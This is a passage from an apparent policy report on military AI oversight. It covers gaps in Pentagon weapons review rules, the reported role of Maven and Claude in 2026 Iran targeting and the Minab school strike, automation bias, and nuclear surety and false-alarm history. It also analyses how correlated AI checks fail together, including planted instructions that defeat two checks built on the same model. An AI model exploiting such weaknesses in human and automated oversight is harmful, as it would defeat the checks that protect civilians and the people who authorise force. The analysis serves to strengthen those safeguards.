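A program could search intelligence files, propose 1,000 targets, rank them and display their coordinates. Because it fires nothing, officials can treat it as outside the definition of a weapon system, and the directive then doesn't cover it. An officer could then pick a target from the list and launch a cruise missile. The missile is semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, so it doesn't need senior review either. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also allows the weapon to identify potential targets and rank the selected ones, as long as an operator makes the selection.

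Under the rules, neither the program nor the missile needs senior approval, although together they may carry out most of the steps in finding and striking a target. The directive mainly addresses weapons that hit something their operators didn't choose. An error in the list can instead lead an operator to choose the wrong target, which the missile then hits as intended.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose to close this gap with a test based on what a system does. Extra oversight would apply to any system that relies on modern AI, with its risks such as misidentifying targets, to make or advise on decisions about lethal force, even if a human approves those decisions. This would clearly cover the hypothetical program, but it might also cover a summariser whose reports reach a targeting officer. The department could keep the number of reviews manageable by limiting the extra oversight to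 software that names or ranks specific targets.

Article 36 may already cover more than the directive, because "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon". Some legal scholars, including Klaudia Klonowska, have argued that states should review decision-support software under Article 36. It is hard to know how many states do this, because they disclose so little about their reviews.

Other American procedures apply to the program. It needs an authorisation to operate, testers may have to assess it, and commanders who use it must follow the law of war. But no public rule requires the three senior officials to ask whether the program lets people exercise enough judgment.

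### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is the largest known test of such software. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, uses "a variety of AI tools", its spokesman told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*. He declined to name the tools but said they screen incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on verification and harder questions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. No official figure shows how many of these targets began as an AI recommendation.

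The details of the software's role come from anonymous sources. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) reports that sources told The Washington Post that Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude built in, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Manson's sources described Claude as central to the operations, but neither account ties Claude to a particular strike. No frontier model is publicly known to operate inside an autonomous weapon.

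On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. The finding is neither binding nor a court verdict.

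Most of what is known about the causes comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. An analyst reportedly noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Such lists had once taken hours to prepare, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

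The officials said that some of Central Command's staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The inquiry also looked at the lack of a site review by Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory.

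The New York Times found that targeting staff had used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with commercial satellite images, which show walls separating the site from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The full inquiry might explain the discrepancy. In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold back its report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while the department said the investigation was continuing.

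The school was already wrongly listed as a military site in a database that people maintained, and these accounts don't show that AI made the mistake. A slower staff using the same entry might have approved the same strike. It is more plausible that the software moved an old error through the process faster than anyone examined it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

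The staff should have kept the database up to date, as someone who holds the enforcement view could point out. But stricter enforcement would not have brought back the civilian-harm review, because skipping it broke no rule. The review would have to become mandatory, which is a small example of the extension view. Even then, it might not have saved the school, since the reviewers might have trusted the same database entry.

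### How people respond to a machine's advice

The American military learned long before Maven that a human supervisor may not stop an automated system's mistake. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery received no valid signal identifying it as friendly. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

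The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had performed well against Iraqi missiles. It identified three shortcomings behind the attacks on friendly aircraft. The identification equipment often worked poorly. Batteries lacked a good shared picture of the aircraft around them. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

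Automation was therefore only part of the cause, and the number of opportunities for error also mattered. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near as many as 60 Patriot batteries, and the board reasoned that with millions of possible encounters, even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. The same reasoning applies to a system that proposes thousands of targets.

Under Directive 3000.09, a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would normally be exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it and can stop an engagement. It would still need testing and a legal review. The exemption makes sense for a weapon that must react within seconds, but it relies on the operator's ability to intervene, which failed in 2003.

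Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment on this bias with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, which they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn compared participants' reactions with their knowledge of AI.

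People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's self-confidence also made a difference. A short introductory course might therefore make staff too trusting, although the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not test a course. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the results can't predict how often a trained targeting officer would defer to Maven.

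Expertise may offer less protection than the experiment suggests. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of laboratory and aviation research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. Complacency, meaning too little monitoring of the machine, appeared mainly when people had several tasks competing for attention, as staff in a wartime headquarters do. The most relevant evidence from 2026 on military staff is the Minab inquiry, which outsiders know only second-hand.

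AI agents are even harder to supervise. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody can judge whether an operator trusts an agent too much without first measuring the agent's reliability. If that reliability changes from week to week, so does the right amount of trust.

### How long a reviewer has

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets in a day and two reviewers, each working eight hours, have to approve or reject them. If each recommendation goes to one reviewer, the time available for it is

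2 × 8 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 57.6 seconds,

or about 58 seconds with no breaks. If both reviewers must check every recommendation, the figure falls to about 29 seconds.

In 58 seconds, a reviewer can read a short description, look at one image and confirm that the coordinates match it. She probably doesn't have time to find out when the image was taken, look for a newer one and search a separate system for an analyst's notes. If a proper check takes ten minutes, two reviewers working eight-hour shifts can check 96 targets a day. Checking all 1,000 would take about 167 hours, so finishing in a day would require 21 reviewers.

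The reviewers could save time for difficult cases by sorting the list first. If they spent 30 seconds on each of 900 easy cases, they would have about five minutes for each of the remaining 100. This works only if the dangerous mistakes are among the cases that look difficult. If the accounts of Minab are right, the school would have looked easy, because its database entry clearly labelled it as military and nothing else in the database contradicted the label.

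The number of bad targets that get through depends on how carefully reviewers check the list. If 2% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the list contains 20 bad targets. The headquarters can truthfully say that a human approved every target whether reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones and let four through, or catch 20% and let 16 through.

These figures are illustrative and do not reconstruct the first day of the Iran war. Planners had probably spent years preparing many of the targets struck that day, and the number of people who reviewed them is not public. Maven may also save time elsewhere and leave more for verification, as Central Command says, but commanders could use that time to strike more targets instead of checking them more carefully. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the systems' main purpose is to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

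### When approval is real

People also make deadly targeting errors without AI. In 1999, American planners relying on outdated records selected the wrong building in Belgrade, and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy, killing three people. In August 2021, American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. These cases suggest that removing AI would not be enough to make approval reliable. A program could have helped in Belgrade by comparing the records with a current address list.

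Software can check people's work as well as speed it up. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. That person told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. One anonymous statement is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how many errors the functions missed. Staff who know that Maven now checks for outdated intelligence will also have more reason to stop checking for it themselves.

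Some kinds of training have better evidence behind them than the general instructions that Parasuraman and Manzey found ineffective. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey published an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program fail during training checked its later advice more carefully than those who had only been warned that it could fail, though the training did not remove the risk completely. The sample was small and the plant was simulated, but a headquarters could easily copy the method.

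One reason to limit workload is experimental evidence that complacency grows when tasks compete for attention. Another is that no interface will let one person do ten minutes of checking in 58 seconds. Better design can shorten the check, for instance by showing the date of every image beside the target and connecting the database to analysts' notes. According to the officials' account, targeting staff could have found the 2019 observation about Minab if such a connection had existed.

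Human approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer has enough time to examine the target, enough information to tell if it is wrong, and the authority to refuse it. None of these makes up for the lack of another. A reviewer with an hour to spend will still approve a school as a target if every source she can open describes it as a barracks. A reviewer who notices the playground markings but can only add a comment to the file depends on someone else reading it. The authority to refuse must also hold up under pressure from superiors, because officers will learn to approve targets if they have to explain every refusal but no approval.

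Before a war, a headquarters could test how well its reviewers catch bad targets. During an exercise, it could plant 20 bad targets among 1,000 recommendations, some with obvious faults and others whose only fault is an old photograph, and count how many the reviewers reject at the pace it expects in combat. It could also record whether their commander upholds the rejections. If the reviewers approved most of the bad targets, the headquarters would need more reviewers, better information or a shorter list.

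## Nuclear weapons procedures and what their accident record shows

Armed forces have tried harder to make human approval a real safeguard for nuclear weapons than for anything else. The United States has kept thousands of these weapons for decades without an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. This record is the best evidence that procedures can contain the risks of a dangerous technology. But historians have found many occasions when the procedures nearly failed, and AI could make some of those failures more likely.

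### Always and never

Nuclear surety is the American term for the rules and devices that prevent accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use of nuclear weapons while keeping them usable. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. These aims conflict because every added lock could itself fail after a valid order. Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to commit a weapon, as the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* explains.

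The two-person rule requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Launch equipment can also physically require two people. The Titan II missile, which the United States retired in 1987, would launch only if two keys were turned at the same time, and Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that the switches were too far apart for one person to operate both.

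Certification requires a security clearance, an interview, and a check of the person's medical fitness, personnel file and qualifications. Officials repeat the evaluation periodically, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses access to the weapons.

Even a certified crew can't launch a missile on its own, because it needs a code that commanders transmit after the president orders a launch. Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that blocks arming until somebody enters the right code.

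Inside the warhead, a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that cause a detonation. Energy can pass only through two switches called stronglinks, each of which responds to a single complicated pattern of pulses. A person has to enter the first pattern, which the weapon may not store. The second normally comes from a sensor that detects the flight path of a real attack. Any other signal, such as one from a lightning strike, makes the switch lock. In a fire hot enough to destroy the barrier, another essential part, the weaklink, fails first and makes the weapon inoperable.

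Designers must keep the chance of a premature nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any credible accident. They can aim for such low probabilities because the hardware has a fixed design and only a few signals can set it off. One safeguard, the weaklink, is a part needed for detonation that is designed to fail in a fire, whether or not anyone notices or understands the fire.

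Very little of this applies to an AI agent, which chooses among many actions and may change as it works. The department also can't assign two knowledgeable people to each of more than 100,000 agents. The closest software equivalent to the stronglink is the separate program, described in the section on testing, that blocks an agent's forbidden actions.

The president alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and the two-person rule does not apply to that decision. Officers and crews check that an order is authentic, but the codes will be valid even if the president has ordered retaliation against an attack that never happened.

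### Confirming an attack

A missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in less than 30 minutes (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engine soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile later in its flight. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, a satellite detects the launch after one minute. Three minutes later, the warning teams must say whether they have no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way.

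The United States guards against false warnings by seeking confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects, a practice called dual phenomenology. In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely detect five American missiles. Clouds can set off an infrared sensor, but they don't produce a missile track on radar. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

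*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the American warning system as set out in a partly redacted instruction from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. The instruction states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". For attacks on American forces abroad, commanders accepted more false reports in exchange for speed, while warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States left little room for error. The systems for these two kinds of warning shared satellites and ground sites, so one fault could affect both.

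In peacetime, an operator in the faster system must take two actions to release a report, which prevents slips. During a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one action. This saves a few seconds but removes a safeguard when a false report could do the most harm.

### Why leaders are likely to keep the decision

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments will not let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a model on, and an enemy could try to manipulate the model's inputs. American law already calls for a human in the loop, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control. But the argument depends mainly on leaders' own interests. Politicians who wouldn't let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice are even less likely to let one decide whether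 to start a nuclear war, and authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to share such power.

Militaries also have little need for AI in this role. AI helps most when forces must find and strike moving targets repeatedly over weeks, whereas nuclear targets are usually large and chosen in advance. The same article cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Published requests may leave out the most secret projects, so the review is only modest evidence.

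Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, agrees that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is a strong point in favour of containment, because leaders have a personal reason to keep the rule that a human decides. Rules that people want to follow need far less enforcement than, say, rules about personal accounts on office computers.

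Leaders have, however, given up some control when they feared that an attack would kill them or cut them off. President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep people in the launch process. This history supports the AI Frontiers argument about machines, but it suggests that fear of a surprise attack can weaken a leader's wish to keep control.

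### How AI could mislead the people who decide

Lin imagines an automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human is formally in the loop because the leader makes the final decision, but the leader has no other information with which to judge the recommendation, and automation bias makes it harder to reject.

AI could also influence the decision from outside the nuclear system. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped their picture of a crisis. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that introduced AI to help analyse drone video. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

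The hypothetical summariser from the earlier sections could cause this kind of problem. Suppose it summarises a report of Russian submarines leaving port but omits the source's warning that the report is doubtful. An analyst cites the summary in an assessment, and a second assessment cites the first. When a satellite detects an ambiguous flash that night, the officers on duty already expect an attack. All of this could happen without anyone breaking a procedure or connecting the summariser to a nuclear system.

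Sources disagree about how far AI has already entered these systems. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) thought it highly likely that integration had begun, and expected AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support. Shanahan wrote two months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he considered indirect use almost certain. In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon, though some work continued in areas such as cybersecurity. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, by contrast, reports that AI is increasingly entering systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch.

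These accounts differ partly because it is hard to say where the nuclear system ends. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was seeking software to combine video, radar, satellite images and classified reports into alerts about missile threats. The unit wanted results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to analysts or directly into automated workflows. The published request does not describe the project as part of nuclear command, but officers who warn of nuclear attack could obviously use the same alerts.

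Such software could make a mistaken launch less likely. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that it could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, rule out objects whose speed or shape is wrong for a missile, and recognise when a sensor is faulty. The last of these could be especially useful because faulty equipment has caused several past false alarms. A tired officer with four minutes to judge a signal might make a worse decision without the software.

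Lin considers a use of AI less risky if mistakes have small consequences, people have time to check the output, someone can compare it with the truth, and the rest of the system keeps working without the AI. Predicting when a truck part will wear out meets most of these criteria. Judging whether a missile attack has begun meets very few, because the stakes are enormous, the time is short, and there may be no way to confirm an attack until the first explosion.

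### Risk limits in place of "human in the loop"

Saltini and Pan (2024) propose in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that states commit to a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch, because a promise of human control does not limit how often the human will be wrong. Their example of a possible limit is a chance below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state could choose its own mix of AI, older equipment and people, as long as the whole system stayed below the limit.

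The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. Early regulators listed the safety equipment a reactor needed, without calculating how likely any particular accident was. A large American study in 1975 traced chains of failures and estimated their probabilities. Regulators used such methods more widely after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

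The main tool is an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches each time a safeguard could stop it. For an invented example, suppose an AI warning system falsely reports an attack once a year. An automatic cross-check misses the error 1% of the time, officers miss it 1% of the time, and a president who receives the false warning orders a launch one time in 1,000. If these chances are independent, the yearly risk from this fault is

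1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million. This one fault would use up the entire allowance, so the designers would have to improve a safeguard or remove the AI from that task.

The method requires people to write down what they are relying on, which a promise to keep a "human in the loop" never does. It can also show which safeguard is most worth spending more on. But there is hardly any data for some of the numbers it needs. Engineers can study thousands of valves to learn how often one sticks, but nobody knows how often a president would launch on a false warning, and the answer surely depends on the president and the crisis. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failures badly. They add that if states find the risk impossible to calculate, that would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

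Direct evidence can't confirm such a low figure either, since by the rule of three from the section on testing, a state would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Its claim would have to rest on separate estimates for each part of the system, and rivals would have little reason to trust estimates they couldn't check. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls for independent audits and regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, which would help rivals check such claims. It may be more practical to start with the general goal that Saltini and Pan state before the number, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. A state could test this by comparing the old and new systems on the same exercises, without knowing the exact risk of either.

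### Two theories of accidents

An event tree includes only the chains of failure somebody has thought of. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems the worst accidents will come from chains that nobody foresaw. He developed the theory after Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Other readings seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water.

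Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't readily see. It is tightly coupled if its steps follow one another so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to interrupt. A university is complex, but people there usually have time to correct a mistake. In a system with both properties, Perrow expected serious accidents sooner or later, even with good equipment and conscientious staff. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they may be rare.

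He doubted that more safeguards would solve the problem, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system. He also thought such systems make impossible demands on managers, who must give operators freedom to improvise when an unforeseen problem arises but also have them follow orders exactly because the process can't pause.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, electricity supply and the US Navy's aircraft carriers because these organisations seemed to meet both demands. On the carriers, young crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with very few serious accidents. In their account, these organisations put safety ahead of other goals, had people check one another's work, trained constantly and learned from small mistakes. Authority on a carrier also shifts with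 the situation, so officers give the orders in quiet periods but anyone on deck who sees a danger can stop a landing.

The American nuclear system resembles these organisations in its discipline, training and budget. But nuclear crews have only exercises, while a carrier crew lands real aircraft every day and quickly learns of its mistakes. The nuclear warning system also has the properties that worried Perrow. Cortino and Murphy describe a patchwork of more than 250 components that grew over decades, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner call the warning, decision and targeting functions interdependent and tightly coupled.

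### What Sagan found

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories. There had been no accidental nuclear war to study, so he searched archives for near-misses. If the Berkeley researchers were right, he expected to find few serious ones and good evidence that the military had learned from them. If Perrow was right, he expected to find many, including some that safety measures had helped to cause. Sagan considered the nuclear forces a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had many of the advantages supposed to produce high reliability.

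He found several alarming cases from the Cuban Missile Crisis alone. On October 25, 1962, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and rang the bell that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

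Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. Nothing exploded at the predicted time of impact.

Sagan describes a safeguard for the warning system that could itself have caused a false alarm. In the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or only its communications had failed. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed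 both the radar and the bomber, and commanders would have seen the signs they expected from a Soviet attack.

On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live warning computer, and screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Similar warnings appeared at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command. Missile crews went on higher alert and fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president on board. Within minutes, officers had checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles.

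Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 alarm for a real attack, because a realistic exercise includes everything the sensors would report. But that depends on where the AI got its data. If it used the same computer as the screens, it would have detected the same false attack, probably with high confidence. With its own connections to the satellites and radars, it might have detected the contradiction between their data and the screens sooner than the officers did.

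NORAD then built a separate facility for tests, but a different fault caused another false warning within seven months. On June 3, 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles and soon many more, while other command posts saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines before officers concluded that the warning was false. The fault recurred on June 6. NORAD's computer constantly sent test messages to show that its lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip, worth less than a dollar, replaced some of the zeros with twos.

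Sagan concluded that this history fitted Perrow's theory better. A test tape had contributed to a false alarm in 1962, and test data caused a much larger one in 1979, so the lesson had not lasted. Officials also had reasons to hide mistakes that would damage their careers. La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had invented a contest between two groups of researchers who were studying different questions, and that his own group had never said good organisation could rule out accidents.

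The same cases can be read more favourably. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked the warnings against reports from the sensor sites and called off the alarms before anyone recommended a launch. Sagan's evidence shows serious errors getting into the system, but also other safeguards catching them. Whether that reflects good design or luck depends on how likely the last safeguard was to work, and a few incidents aren't enough to estimate that likelihood.

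On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the Air Force planned to retire the missiles. Six still carried nuclear warheads by mistake. The storage crew, the drivers and the loading team all failed to notice, and an officer on the bomber inspected only the six missiles under the other wing, which had no nuclear warheads. The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the usual nuclear guards and flew to Louisiana the next day. About 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing.

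People had skipped checks that the rules required, as the enforcement view would predict. Investigators later found that the Air Force had paid less attention to its nuclear mission since the Cold War. The failure is also consistent with the view of La Porte's group, which thought reliability needed constant practice and a high priority for safety, among other conditions. The devices in the warheads still protected people after the procedures failed, because the warheads could not have detonated without the proper signals.

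### What the absence of an accidental detonation proves

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons that happened between 1950 and 1980, including fires, crashes and bombs that fell from aircraft. None caused a nuclear explosion. If each had been an independent trial with the same risk, the rule of three would put the chance that an accident causes a nuclear explosion at no more than about 3 ÷ 32, or 9%. The official limit is one in a million per accident. The accident record is therefore consistent with the limit, but also with a risk tens of thousands of times higher.

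Even the 9% figure makes the record look better than it was, because some of those weapons lacked the nuclear material needed for an explosion. Others came closer to exploding than the count suggests. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. Parker Jones, a government weapons engineer, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

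The design of modern warheads and tests of their individual parts are better evidence of their safety than the accident record is. Engineers can put a stronglink in a fire or strike it with artificial lightning thousands of times, and they can explain in physical terms why it should lock. The record adds some support, since a gross error in their reasoning would probably have come to light by now.

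The record is much weaker evidence about mistaken launches. Stronglinks prevent a crash from causing a nuclear explosion, but they are designed to open when a president orders an attack, even if the order is based on a false warning. If the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war were constant, about 80 years without one would rule out a risk above roughly 4%, which is far too high a limit to be comforting. The risk has also varied a great deal, and was much higher in October 1962 than in quieter years. If the military adds AI to its warning systems, the record from earlier years will be evidence about a different system.

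### When two checks fail together

Most of these procedures rely on redundancy, meaning that a second safeguard should catch what the first one misses. If two checks each miss 1% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss the same error

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, or 0.01%. Out of a million errors, 100 would get past both.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause that defeats both at once, such as a false entry in a database they both consult. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared cause lets through 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, of all errors. The remaining misses of each check amount to 0.9% and are still independent, so the total is

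0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081,

or about 0.11%. Out of a million errors, 1,081 would get through, nearly 11 times as many as before, although neither check has become any less accurate by itself.

A third check of the same kind would hardly help. If the shared cause defeats it as well, the rate at which all the checks fail together falls only from 0.108% to just over 0.1%. With full independence, the third check would cut that rate from 0.01% to 0.0001%. Getting much below 0.1% when the checks share a cause of failure requires removing that cause or making it rarer.

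In the event tree above, the automatic cross-check and the officers each miss 1% of false warnings. If a tenth of their misses have a common cause, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 925,000. Testing the two safeguards separately would not reveal this dependence, because each would still catch 99% of false warnings. Testers can detect it only by giving both safeguards the same false warnings and counting how often both miss them.

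At Minot, successive inspections probably failed because each crew trusted that the previous one had checked the missiles. The inspections looked independent on paper, but together they gave little more protection than the first alone. Staff who assume that AI has already examined a warning could make the same mistake.

Two AI checks that run on the same model almost inevitably share causes of failure. Their weights are identical, so they have learned the same false patterns and lack the same knowledge. If both receive the same data, a situation that causes one to err will usually cause the other to err, and a planted instruction that works on one is likely to work on both. A faulty update from the supplier reaches both on the same day. Different instructions or randomness in the output will make their answers differ at times, but not reliably in the cases that matter. If half of their misses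 had a common cause, the rate at which both miss would be about 0.5%, only half the 1% rate of a single check.

Models from different companies are more independent, but they can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023) lists research into redundant algorithms with different training data among the possible fail-safes. Different training data should help, but the department would still have to measure how often the algorithms fail together.

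People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Across a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

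Satellites and radars are valuable as a pair because few things can fool both. Richter and Tom write in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that using AI to combine their data could weaken that protection. A combined assessment can be faster and less sensitive to noise, and it may still work if one sensor is lost. But an officer who sees only "attack, 97% confidence" can't tell whether both sensors detected missiles or the model relied heavily on one. Richter and Tom judge that China, whose researchers are optimistic about such systems, probably lacks a firm rule requiring two separate confirmations, although outsiders can't be sure.

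A warning centre could use AI and still keep the two confirmations separate. One program would assess the satellite data and another the radar data, and officers would see both results before any combined verdict. The two programs should use different models, with different training data and separate updates. Officers would also need a direct line to staff at the sensor sites, as they had in 1979, and enough time to use it.

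## Speed, waivers and the enforcement of existing rules

An officer comparing two separate warnings needs time and colleagues, and so do the people who authorise software, test systems and review weapons. A department can take away both without changing any rule. Leaders can shorten a check, waive it, or leave too few people to carry it out. Since 2025, the Pentagon has taken steps towards all three, partly on purpose, because its leaders consider delay the greater danger.

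### The January 2026 strategy

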